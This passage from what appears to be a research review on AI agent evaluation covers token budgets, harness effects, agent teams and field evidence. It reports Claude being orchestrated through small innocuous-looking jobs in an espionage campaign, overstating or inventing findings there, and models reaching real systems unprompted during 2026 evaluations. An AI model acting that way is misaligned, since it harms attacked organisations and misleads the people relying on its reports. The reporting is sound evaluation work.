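The link between task length and token use is also loose for tasks of similar length. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) studied 500 software tasks that experts had sorted by how long they would take a person. About 11% of the tasks rated at over an hour used fewer tokens than the average task rated at under 15 minutes. These figures count all the tokens agents used, including wasted ones, while AISI looked at the successful attempt that used the fewest. The tasks probably also covered a narrower range of lengths than AISI's, which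 makes any trend harder to see. A token limit is therefore most likely to distort a test whose tasks range from minutes to days.

### Time horizons and the speed of progress

Researchers often summarize progress with a *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a given probability. AISI, which uses a probability of 80%, estimates that raising the budget from 2.5 to 50 million tokens lifts the time horizon of the best current models on hacking exercises from about 2 hours to 14. The horizon of one recent model rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours.

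Estimated progress was also faster with the larger budget. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens. If horizons double every five months under the small budget, they would double about every three months under the larger one, growing about 14-fold in a year instead of fivefold.

The 14-hour figure is less certain than the direction of the change. In May 2026, the longest task in AISI's set took 12 hours, and only six took eight hours or more. AISI wrote then that success rates without the small limit were too high to calculate time horizons. It keeps the limit so that it can still measure the models and compare them over time, and acknowledges that this understates what they can do.

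A steeper trend at large budgets doesn't necessarily mean that companies are merely buying progress with more computing. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that a longer task would also cost more if a person did it, so total spending can rise while the model's cost as a share of the human cost stays the same. The essay *AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting less affordable* counted only successes that cost less than a set share of the human price, from a quarter down to 1/32, and found that progress was just as fast. This result and the steeper trend can both be true, because a limit of a quarter of the human cost allows more spending on longer tasks, while a limit of 2.5 million tokens is the same for a ten-minute task and a ten-hour one.

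### Rebuilding a whole program

Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark built with METR, shows what can happen when the budget suits a very long task. The model has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code or using the internet. It can run the original, read the documentation and test its own version any number of times. The new program must produce exactly the same output as the original on hundreds or thousands of tests, about a third of which the model never sees.

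Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology program with about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. Many software benchmarks stop a run once it has cost $1 to $10. If the cost was spread evenly over the 14 hours, a $10 limit would have stopped this run after about 33 minutes. Even two weeks of an engineer's work would cost $12,000, almost 50 times as much as the run, at the $150 an hour METR uses for skilled programmers in another study.

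The best versions of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests. The benchmark's strict rule counts that as a failure, though Epoch AI reasonably describes the result as near-perfect. Another task ran for 19 days and cost $2,600. When the benchmark came out in June 2026, Opus 4.7 led with 56% of tasks solved, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* noted that every model still failed on the most complex programs. The budget alone doesn't explain the 56%, since the developers estimated that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% (quoted in Clark, *Import AI 466*, 2026).

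The models had probably seen some of the original programs in training, because the code is public. Epoch AI screened for this and found that models rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorized and failed on some they had memorized. Memory may still have helped. MirrorCode also favors long runs more than most work does, because the original program provides an exact answer to almost any question about what the new one should do. The leaderboard now allows 10 billion tokens per attempt, 4,000 times AISI's small token limit, and seven days.

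### Where more computing stops helping

All six models in McFadyen and colleagues' study plateaued on HealthBench within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI's explanation is that extra computing helps most when an agent can check its work, for instance by running code, and a medical conversation offers little to check against. On three of the five benchmarks, at least 92% of the failed runs without feedback ended because the model kept repeating an answer, so a larger token budget would not have changed the outcome.

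Ahead of a forthcoming paper, AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set. A user who needs one of those tasks could get worse results by switching to a model with a higher capability curve.

Long runs can also become inefficient while they are still making progress. *Expenditure horizon* (METR, 2026) describes agents that tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. METR estimated, based partly on interviews with two contributors, that people need about $2,500 of labor for each 1% improvement. The agents' runs cost more than $10,000, but no agent matched or beat people at budgets above $3,000, and GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real improvement. METR's harness encouraged many costly experiments, so a better one would probably lower the cost,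 but METR doubts that it would raise the best training speed the agents reached.

*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) found a similar pattern in open-ended tasks. A single long run improved quickly at first, then fell behind a set of independent attempts that used the same total number of tokens. Human contestants, by contrast, kept improving. A user with a large budget may therefore get better results by restarting the agent occasionally.

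Mixing the two approaches can work better than using either alone. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a 27-billion-parameter model with a budget of 100 agents on 12 long, automatically scored tasks. Ten separate teams of ten agents beat 100 agents working alone on 10 of the tasks, and beat a single team of 100 on all four tasks that included that comparison. At equal cost, the small teams beat a leading commercial model on half of the tasks.

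## Does the surrounding software matter less as models improve?

Changing the harness moved GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 by more than 35 points, but the plainer harness discarded the model's reasoning between moves. Programmers usually choose between mature products that keep a record of the work and let the model run commands. A model that can plan, write its own tools and check its own results may not need much more than that. If so, the part of the elicitation gap that comes from the harness should shrink with each generation. Coding tests from 2026 mostly support this when both harnesses are competent. Harnesses still matter when a task needs something the model lacks, such as the commands for an unfamiliar program, and some elaborate harnesses make good models perform worse.

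### The case for thin harnesses

Coding models now practice as agents during post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) hypothesizes that this practice teaches the model what engineers used to program into the harness: searching for the next thing to try, recovering from a failed step and deciding when a result is good enough. If so, a specialized harness would help a weak model a great deal and a strong one hardly at all.

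Older results also suggest that the surrounding software, or harness, matters less as models improve. In *Putting It All into Context* (2025), researchers gave Gemini 1.5 Pro a whole codebase in one long prompt, compressed where necessary. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from real software projects, this beat the best elaborate harness they tried by 6 percentage points. In published scores that Guo and colleagues list for the same benchmark, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the harness, while Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%. The tendency of scores to bunch together near the top of a scale can't fully explain this narrowing, because the odds of success in the best harness were 2.3 times those in the worst for the older model and only 1.3 times for the newer ones.

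Different teams produced these scores, though, and the later range mixes two models. Public leaderboards can't answer the question either. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) examined 168 entries for SWE-bench Verified and found that 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one harness, so the leaderboard doesn't show how those 93 would have done in another. Harnesses may also have become more alike as the models improved, since designers have had time to copy one another.

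Some researchers have tried to train a harness's help into a model. In *Harness-Zero* (2026), a model trains inside a specialized harness and then works in a generic one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that such a model can beat the original model using the specialized harness, and that it keeps over 80% of the behaviors the harness had produced. *TeachRSI²* (2026) found that its model absorbed less. Training raised the model's score in a minimal harness from 42.05% to 50.13%, but the full harness's advantage shrank by only 1.59 points because the model had mostly improved in both. There may also be a hard limit, since Gai and colleagues' theorem implies that a model of fixed depth can't absorb every search into a single pass.

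*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) predicts which parts of a harness will remain useful as models improve. Aids that make up for a model's weakness, such as detailed step-by-step instructions, tend to become unnecessary. The need for parts that manage context or separate roles doesn't obviously depend on how strong the model is, and a task longer than the context window will always need some harness. These claims are reasoned opinion that the paper doesn't test. They imply that two harnesses should perform equally well when both cover what the task needs, however different they look.

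### Three harnesses on nearly 500 tasks

The most careful test of this is *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026), a Shandong University study that ran seven models through three unmodified harnesses. The simplest, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model a command line and doesn't shorten a long history. Claude Code adds tools for reading, searching and editing files, and summarizes the history when it grows too long. It sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every call, compared with 800 for mini-SWE-agent and 7,000 for OpenCode, an open-source product.

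All seven models attempted the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which each take a person at least an hour. Four of them also attempted 447 other tasks, 445 of which could count toward the score. On this larger set, Claude Code averaged 0.2 points more than mini-SWE-agent, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2. For any one model, the data rule out only a gap of more than five points.

Liu and Han also reran the same model in the same harness, which earlier comparisons had seldom done. On the hardest tasks, a typical rerun flipped 13% of outcomes between pass and fail. Switching the harness also flipped 13%, and switching the model flipped 26%. With only one run per harness, researchers can easily mistake this variation for an effect of the harness. On 45 tasks, even a true 13-point difference would be statistically significant only about half the time.

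Two exceptions stand out. With Qwen3.8-27B, an open model from Alibaba, OpenCode trailed the others by 8 to 9 points on the larger set, probably because the model sometimes hit the limit on the length of a single reply and OpenCode, unlike Claude Code, did not prompt it to continue. This ended 34 runs, 33 of which failed. When Liu and Han raised the limit on the affected tasks, successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146, which fits this explanation but could be due to chance. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks, and the lead held up in a second run. On the larger set, the two harnesses were less than two points apart.

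Harnesses differed much more in cost. With GLM-5.3-Flash, each solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode. With Claude Opus 5.5, the gap in cost per attempt was under 10%. Even mini-SWE-agent, the plainest harness, could be the most expensive. DeepSeek-V4-Flash took 141 steps per task in it, compared with 104 in Claude Code, and each extra step sent a longer history back to the model.

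More engineering of the harness doesn't necessarily improve performance. Liu and Han cite a study in which Ben Sghaier and colleagues tested 35 consecutive releases of one harness with the same model. The score did not improve significantly, but token use nearly doubled. *A coding agent's harness can triple its cost* (Dickson, 2026) describes a similar finding from Berkeley, where researchers ran seven models in three harnesses on 60 tasks. Pass rates differed by a few points between harnesses, while costs differed by much more.

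The agents in the Shandong experiment had no internet access, which a harness can provide. Liu and Han removed it because, in early runs with web access, 71% of attempts by DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix from GitHub. The tasks are also fairly short. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) found that common benchmark tasks take a third to half as many tokens and turns as real work, so memory problems come up less often in the tests.

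### Averages that hide opposite effects

Companies that sell a model often sell a harness built for it. *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) tested whether that pairing works best, using private tasks that the models could not have seen in public training data. The study ran Claude Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's harness and GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's, then compared each with the same model in deepagents, a harness that works with any company's models. Each combination of model and harness was tested on the same 80 tasks, usually twice. Compared with deepagents, Opus scored 1.25 points lower in Anthropic's harness, and GPT-5.5 scored 1.25 points higher in OpenAI's. The uncertainty intervals for both differences include zero but are wide enough to allow differences of several points, so the study doesn't show that the harnesses are equivalent.

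The small average for Opus conceals two large differences. On 61 tasks from company codebases, Anthropic's harness scored 9.0 points lower than deepagents. On 19 programming-contest problems, it scored 23.7 points higher. Weighted by the number of tasks, these nearly cancel out:

(61/80) × (−9.0) + (19/80) × 23.7 ≈ −1.2.

A different mix of tasks would have produced a different winner. But Arjmandi chose this division after seeing the results, and 19 problems is a small sample. The 80 tasks also came from a set of 256, selected by a rule that favored tasks on which the two vendors' systems had disagreed. The reversal needs a new experiment to confirm it.

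Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, compared three open-source harnesses, Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK, on 50 command-line tasks. With each of the two models tested, scores differed by 0 to 8 points between harnesses, but OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. That ratio may be too high. With the Qwen model, Goose's figure works out to about 13,500 tokens per attempt, or 750 for each of 18 turns, which is very little for a harness that keeps resending its history. Vats and Golev mention differences in how the harnesses count tokens as a possible cause of the gap.

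Arjmandi's first version, for example, counted some stored tokens twice and reported that deepagents cost 2.6 times as much per solved task as Anthropic's harness. The corrected estimate is 1.3 to 1.6 times, but because some usage wasn't recorded, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.7 to 2.3.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) compared mini-SWE-agent, OpenCode and another minimal harness, Pi. The three harnesses scored within two points of one another with the models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, but Pi scored well below the other two with a third model, Inkling. The table gives the main averages from these studies and some of the larger differences.

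| Study | Comparison and model | Tasks | Difference in points | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Han | Claude Code minus mini-SWE-agent, average of four models | up to 445 | +0.2 | −0.9 to +1.2 (90%) |
| Liu and Han | OpenCode minus mini-SWE-agent, Qwen3.8-27B | 445 | −9.2 | −12.3 to −6.1 (90%) |
| Arjmandi | Anthropic's harness minus deepagents, Opus 4.8 | 80 | −1.25 | −10.0 to +7.5 (95%) |
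| Arjmandi | OpenAI's harness minus deepagents, GPT-5.5 | 80 | +1.25 | −4.4 to +6.9 (95%) |
| Vats and Golev | Goose minus OpenCode, MiniMax M2.5 | 50 | −8.0 | −18.0 to 0.0 (95%) |
| *SWE-Bench Pro V2* | Pi minus OpenCode, Inkling | about 640 | −7.5 | −10.2 to −4.7 |

### When the harness supplies something missing

Coding suits a thin harness, because models have trained on a great deal of code and a command line lets them do almost anything. Office work in unfamiliar software is different. In *CLAWSBENCH*, Li, Choe and colleagues (2026) built imitations of Gmail, Slack, and Google's calendar, documents and file storage. They tested six models on 44 tasks using four harnesses, though each model ran in only one or two. They could switch two additions on or off separately. One was a set of *skills*, files that explain the commands for each service and that the agent opens when it needs them.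 The other was a list of ten rules, such as to process every item instead of just the first few.

With both the skills and the rules, the success rate ranged from 39% to 64%. Without the skills, agents made over a thousand errors by using commands that didn't exist. General intelligence is of limited use here, since even a brilliant newcomer has to look up the syntax of an unfamiliar program. When all six models had the skills and the rules in the same harness, the top five finished within 10 points of each other. Li and colleagues wrote the rules after studying 1,200 pilot runs, so the rules may work better on this benchmark than in a real office.

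Before collecting any data, Starace recorded a prediction that the strongest models would show the smallest differences between harnesses. The experiment tested this with 139 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that involves web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. Five models each ran in three harnesses: a standard loop, one in which a single model takes turns as planner, worker and reviewer, and one that writes a full plan before acting.

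The results contradicted this prediction. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 14 points higher with its best harness than with its worst, or 28 points higher after Starace excluded attempts affected by a software defect. The gap was 20 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model, and only 6 for GPT-5.5. On the easier questions, the prediction did hold within the Claude family after the same exclusion.

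This is weaker evidence about everyday use than it first appears. Starace ran every model with its reasoning mode off to save money, so a harness that makes the model write a plan may only restore some of the reasoning that customers normally get by leaving that mode on. The standard loop also had a web browser, while the other two had a search tool. The 28-point figure may also be biased. If the defect mostly affected long, difficult attempts, excluding them would make the harnesses with the defect look better than they are. The study still gives good reason not to assume that a stronger model has a smaller elicitation gap.

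### Do different harnesses solve different tasks?

Two harnesses with equal scores could still be useful in different ways if they solved different tasks. *ReCreate* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared five harnesses for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on 300 software tasks. The best harness solved 147 tasks, but 184 were solved by at least one harness and only 52 by all five. Picking the right harness for each task would have raised the score from 49% to 61%. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) found the same with newer models on CORE-Bench, which tests whether an agent can reproduce published research. Picking the best of three harnesses for each task would have given both Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 a score of 100%.

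However, trying five harnesses also gives the model five attempts at each task. Suppose a model always solves 100 of 300 tasks, never solves another 100, and has a 40% chance on each of the rest. One run solves 140 tasks on average. Five runs in the *same* harness solve about 192 at least once, more than the 184 solved using five different harnesses. Liu and Han looked for tasks on which one harness reliably beat another. When only one harness in a pair solved a task in each of two successive rounds, the same harness won both times in 5 cases and the winner changed in 7, about what chance would produce. They could test this on only two models. Still, until someone compares a mixture of harnesses with the same number of reruns of a single harness, the figure of 184 is poor evidence that harnesses have different strengths.

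There is better evidence that harnesses fail in different ways. In Vats and Golev's experiment, Goose tended to stop when it was stuck, OpenHands-SDK sometimes submitted a wrong solution, and OpenCode more often ran out of time. The pattern was broadly the same with both models. For someone who has to check the work, an agent that reports failure can be more useful than one with the same score that doesn't.

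### Harnesses that lower the score

A harness can also make a model perform worse. *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) tested agents on office and database tasks with increasing amounts of material to search. At about 128,000 tokens of material, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 34.0% in a simple loop and 26.7% in Anthropic's more elaborate Claude Agent harness. In the recorded runs, the model often launched helper agents without the tools they needed, then had to do the work itself with its context full of useless text. Sometimes it made up the missing details. Each test had only 75 tasks, so the drop amounts to five or six of them.

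An addition called *programmatic tool calling* helped all four models in that study. The model writes a short program that calls the tools and returns only the final result, so the intermediate output never fills the context. Opus's score rose to 49.3% with Anthropic's version and to 40.0% with one that Zeng and colleagues wrote. GPT-5.2's score rose from 38.7% to 49.3%. Other additions helped only some models. A tool for saving notes raised GPT-5.2's score from 38.7% to 44.0% but lowered DeepSeek-V3.2's from 10.7% to 8.0%.

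*Harness-Zero* found a similar divide when a second copy of the model reviewed each step. Compared with a fixed harness that already contained lessons from earlier runs, review raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score by 1 point and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's by 4, but lowered the much weaker Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's by 12. The Qwen reviewer replaced two-thirds of the steps it reviewed, and its changes did more harm than good. Some kinds of harness may therefore become more useful as models improve, because a weak model can't operate them.

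In other cases, the harness makes an easy job longer. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) tested models on writing single functions for Django, a popular web framework. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on agent work scored 66.6% without a harness and 39.6% in an agent harness with ten steps, where it had to find the relevant code itself. With 75 steps it scored 63.5%, still no better than without a harness.

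### Teams of agents

Many elaborate harnesses divide a job among several agents. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study from Google and MIT, tested when this helps by comparing a single agent with four kinds of team. In the first, the agents work separately and the harness joins their answers. In the second, a coordinator hands out tasks and checks the results. In the third, the agents debate as equals. The fourth combines a coordinator with debate. The study tested 260 combinations across nine models and six benchmarks, with the same total budget for teams and single agents.

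Teams did best on financial analysis. A single agent averaged 34.9%, and a team with a coordinator averaged 63.1%, a relative gain of 81%. One agent could read company filings while another followed the news and a third assessed the effect on operations. Teams did worst on planning tasks in the game Minecraft, where a single agent scored 56.8% and a team of agents working separately scored 17.0%, a relative loss of 70%. To craft a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe and placed six blocks. A team gave one agent the recipe, another the inventory and a third the crafting, although only the crafting needed doing. On SWE-bench Verified, every kind of team did slightly worse than one agent.

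Kim and colleagues conclude that extra agents tend to hurt once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. If so, teams would become less useful as models improve. But the evidence for that exact threshold is weak. On a set of office tasks, debating teams did slightly better than single agents, even though single agents scored 62.9%. On Terminal-Bench, adding a coordinator made results worse, even though single agents scored only 34.4%. The term representing the threshold in the researchers' statistical model was also no longer significant after they allowed for having only six benchmarks. The single agent's score itself remained significant, but that mainly shows that tasks easy for one agent are also easy for a team.

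The token budget may matter more. Each attempt had an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens, which a team had to divide among its members and its discussions. Agents on long tasks now often use millions. Wang, Chen and colleagues found that, with much larger budgets, ten small teams usually beat 100 agents working alone. *Unlocking Model Potentials Through Adaptive Multi-Agent Scaffolding for Efficient Issue Resolution* (2026) reports gains from a team even in coding. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 43.7% to 62.2%. MiniMax M2.5's score on SWE-bench Verified rose by 3.6 points to 79.4%, a change small enough to be random variation between runs.

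Whether a task divides naturally into parts is a better guide than the 45% threshold. Financial analysis and the Minecraft tasks fit this pattern well, but Kim and colleagues inferred it from the results and recorded runs, without testing it by varying how easily a single task divides.

### What separates the cases

The importance of memory has the most direct support. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) compared two ways of handling history while keeping the model and tasks the same. With a tight limit on context, a harness that selected what the model saw at each step raised the number of solved tasks from 43 to 72 out of 169. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), the improvement carried over to three other models. When the context was large enough for the whole history, the two harnesses scored about the same on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. Better memory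 can't make every long attempt succeed, though. In one of Liu and Han's runs, 11 of 45 attempts in mini-SWE-agent overflowed the context, mostly on tasks that the other harnesses also failed.

Experiments also support the role of missing information and tools, which CLAWSBENCH and LOCA-bench each added to a fixed model. Planning aids seem to help stronger models less, as the hypothesis about post-training predicts. *Identical Runs, Different Results* describes a test of four open models in which a planning step made the weaker ones more accurate but only saved money for the stronger ones, though the test ran each setting only once per task.

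Evidence is mixed on whether models do better in the harness they were trained with. Liu and Han cite an experiment by Thangarajah and colleagues in which models trained on one harness's runs lost up to 29 points in another, while the original models varied far less. But DeepSeek-V4-Flash did no better in DeepSeek's own harness than in the other three, and Arjmandi found no clear average benefit from vendors' harnesses. Zeng and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's version of programmatic tool calling beat theirs because it resembles what Claude trained with, but this is a guess because Anthropic hasn't published the details.

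The choice of comparison can by itself produce a large gap in scores. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) found a 27.4-point spread across five harnesses using the same model. But one harness in that study scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. Much of a spread like this may reflect how well each harness was connected to the benchmark.

When Liu and Han removed the command line from Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 still came within one task of its usual score on the 45 hardest problems. It did the same when they removed the editing tools instead. These results suggest that thin coding harnesses don't do well only because a command line can stand in for every other tool. A strong model can apparently manage with any adequate set of tools, at least on this kind of work.

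None of this directly tests whether the gap shrinks from one generation to the next. That would require running several generations of one model family in the same harnesses on the same tasks. Liu and Han's data include one small comparison between generations. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved about 22 of the 45 hardest tasks in both Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent, and 19 in OpenCode. Its replacement, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, solved between 20 and 24 in the first two and 27 in OpenCode. The newer model was better overall, but the spread between harnesses roughly doubled, and OpenCode went from the worst harness to the best.

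## Does real use exceed or fall short of what tests predicted?

People sometimes get far more from a model than its test scores suggest, and sometimes far less. In September 2025, Anthropic discovered that a hacking group had used its coding agent to do most of the work in an espionage campaign. Earlier that year, experienced programmers in a randomized trial took 19% longer to finish their tasks when they could use AI, although they believed it had sped them up.

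### An espionage campaign run through a coding agent

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a group backed by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. It used Claude Code and standard, mostly open-source security tools. The group's own contribution was mainly the software that connected them, which split each operation into small technical jobs for copies of Claude, tracked progress and passed results between stages.

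Anthropic estimates from the speed and pattern of the requests that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as going from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. In another, Claude worked for two to six hours and the operator for 5 to 20 minutes. The human share of the working time in these examples was therefore about 1% to 14%, not counting the time people spent building the software.

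Claude also made mistakes that hindered the attackers. It often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It reported login details that didn't work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The operators had to check all its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Tests of separate skills would have shown that the model could write code, operate security tools and sort through data, but not what it could do when software linked these skills for hours at a time. Each job also looked legitimate on its own, so a test of whether the model refuses individual harmful requests could have missed the attack.

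Even a test of the whole operation could have looked reassuring. Suppose such an attack succeeds against one target in ten. A tester would record a 90% failure rate, but an attacker with 30 independent targets would break into three on average and have a 96% chance of breaking into at least one.

Anthropic didn't publish a forecast that could be checked against these events. It writes that it had expected such abilities to develop, but that how quickly they did stood out. It also suggests that less experienced groups could now carry out similar attacks. This campaign is weak evidence for that, because the group was well funded, professionally coordinated and able to build its own harness.

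### Familiar attacks at a lower price

A year later, other attackers could use ready-made harnesses instead of building their own. In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), a post about AI-assisted attacks. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the post reported that attackers were combining harnesses originally designed for security testing with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. These systems were faster and searched more thoroughly than people working without such software, and they cost little to run.

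The NCSC found nothing new in the weaknesses the agents exploited, and a typical attacker could already get the tools they used. The attacks were noisy, which made them easy to detect. Ordinary good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

Tests of separate skills would have predicted what these attacks were like fairly well, since the agents used known tools against known weaknesses. They would have been much less useful for predicting the number of attacks, which depends heavily on cost. For example, if one system in a hundred has a weakness that is worth $500 to a criminal to exploit, searching a system is worth $5 on average. A search that takes $50 of a skilled person's time loses money, while one that uses $1 of computing makes a profit, even if the person and the model are equally good at searching.

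Test results are also a poor guide to when people will start to use an ability. In June 2026, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned that AI would transform cyberattacks and defense within months. By late September, software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates, but Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, described much the same situation on November 3. Three weeks later, the NCSC announced a marked rise in attacks that had begun in September. Some of the apparent delay may therefore have been a delay in noticing attacks. The rise could also be small compared with the number of newly discovered weaknesses.

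According to the September article, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations over the summer of 2026, without any attacker directing them there. In most cases they got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details.

### Programmers who felt faster than they were

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran the trial of programmers for METR. They recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged over a million lines of code. The developers listed real tasks they wanted to do, and a computer randomly decided, with equal odds, whether they could use AI on each one. They completed 246 tasks, averaging about two hours each. When they could use AI, they mostly chose Cursor,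 a code editor with a built-in agent, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The developers' tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Before starting, they had predicted that AI would cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine learning researchers 38%.

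Screen recordings show that when the developers used AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but some of their time went to writing prompts, waiting for answers and reviewing them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. They also lost more time on the tasks they knew best. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes and found support for five, including the developers' familiarity with the code and the AI's unreliability, but they warn that the trial was too small to test these explanations individually.

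Early results from a related experiment help explain why coding benchmarks had suggested better results. Agents working alone with Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of what a task required, but they typically left out documentation or important tests, or broke the project's style rules. A benchmark that only runs the code could count such work as a success even though the project's maintainers would send it back.

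METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, who worked on more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and 47 new ones took 4% less, but both confidence intervals include zero. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) say they don't trust these results, partly because 30% to 50% of developers said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it.

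For example, a developer might have ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand. AI cuts the time by 5% on six of them and by 50% on the other four, reducing the total from 100 hours to 77. If the developer keeps those four out of the trial, it measures a saving of 5% instead of 23%.

METR (2026) therefore considers its new estimates a likely lower bound on the benefit. It had also reduced the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged more developers from taking part. Developers who ran several agents at once had trouble saying how long each task took. The first trial may have had a milder form of the same selection bias. One participant writes in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that they held back some important or daunting tasks for fear of having to do them without AI.

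### Novices in the laboratory

Biology tests raise a more serious concern, because a model that answers expert questions might help an untrained person make something dangerous. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the models' usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. Participants in both groups worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that represent steps in producing a virus from a known genetic sequence.

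The main outcome was completing the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) succeeded. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 procedural steps that the researchers tracked. A statistical model that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

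The trial can't rule out a substantial benefit from AI. Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It also tested models from mid-2025 in ordinary chat windows, and Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as an estimate of the worst case.

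Novices benefited much more when the work was on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks expert questions about laboratory problems, the average score rose from 5.1% to 27.7%. The table compares these studies' results. A *risk ratio* divides one group's success rate by the other's, while an *odds ratio* divides one group's ratio of successes to failures by the other's.

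| People studied | Outcome | Effect of AI | 95% interval, or as published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced developers, early 2025 | Time per task | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Ten of the same developers, from August 2025 | Time per task | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New developers, from August 2025 | Time per task | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |
| Novices in a laboratory | Finishing the three core tasks | Risk ratio 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
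| Novices in a laboratory | Success on a typical task (pooled estimate) | Risk ratio 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |
| Novices at a computer | Correct answers | Odds ratio 4.16 | 2.63 to 6.87 |

The last two rows use different measures. If 5% of answers are correct without AI, an odds ratio of 4.16 means a risk ratio of about 3.6, with an interval from roughly 2.4 to 5.3. This interval barely overlaps with the one for the laboratory tasks. The studies used different people and tasks, so the contrast is only suggestive, but it fits what happened in the laboratory. Both laboratory groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video shows how to handle cells better than text does. The models also often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials, which a novice may not know enough to spot.

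### Why tests can read both low and high

These results are compatible because real use differs from a test in several ways at once. If users have tools, time or ideas that the test lacked, its score is too low. But their work may also include things the test left out, such as an unclear goal, a delicate physical procedure or the need to check every answer. In that case the score is a poor guide to the whole job, because it is a lower bound only for the tasks in the test.

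The cost of checking can by itself turn a benefit into a loss. Let T be the time a person needs without AI, c the time spent on prompting, waiting and checking, and p the chance that the AI's work is usable. If the person has to start from scratch whenever it isn't, the average time with AI is

c + (1 − p)T,

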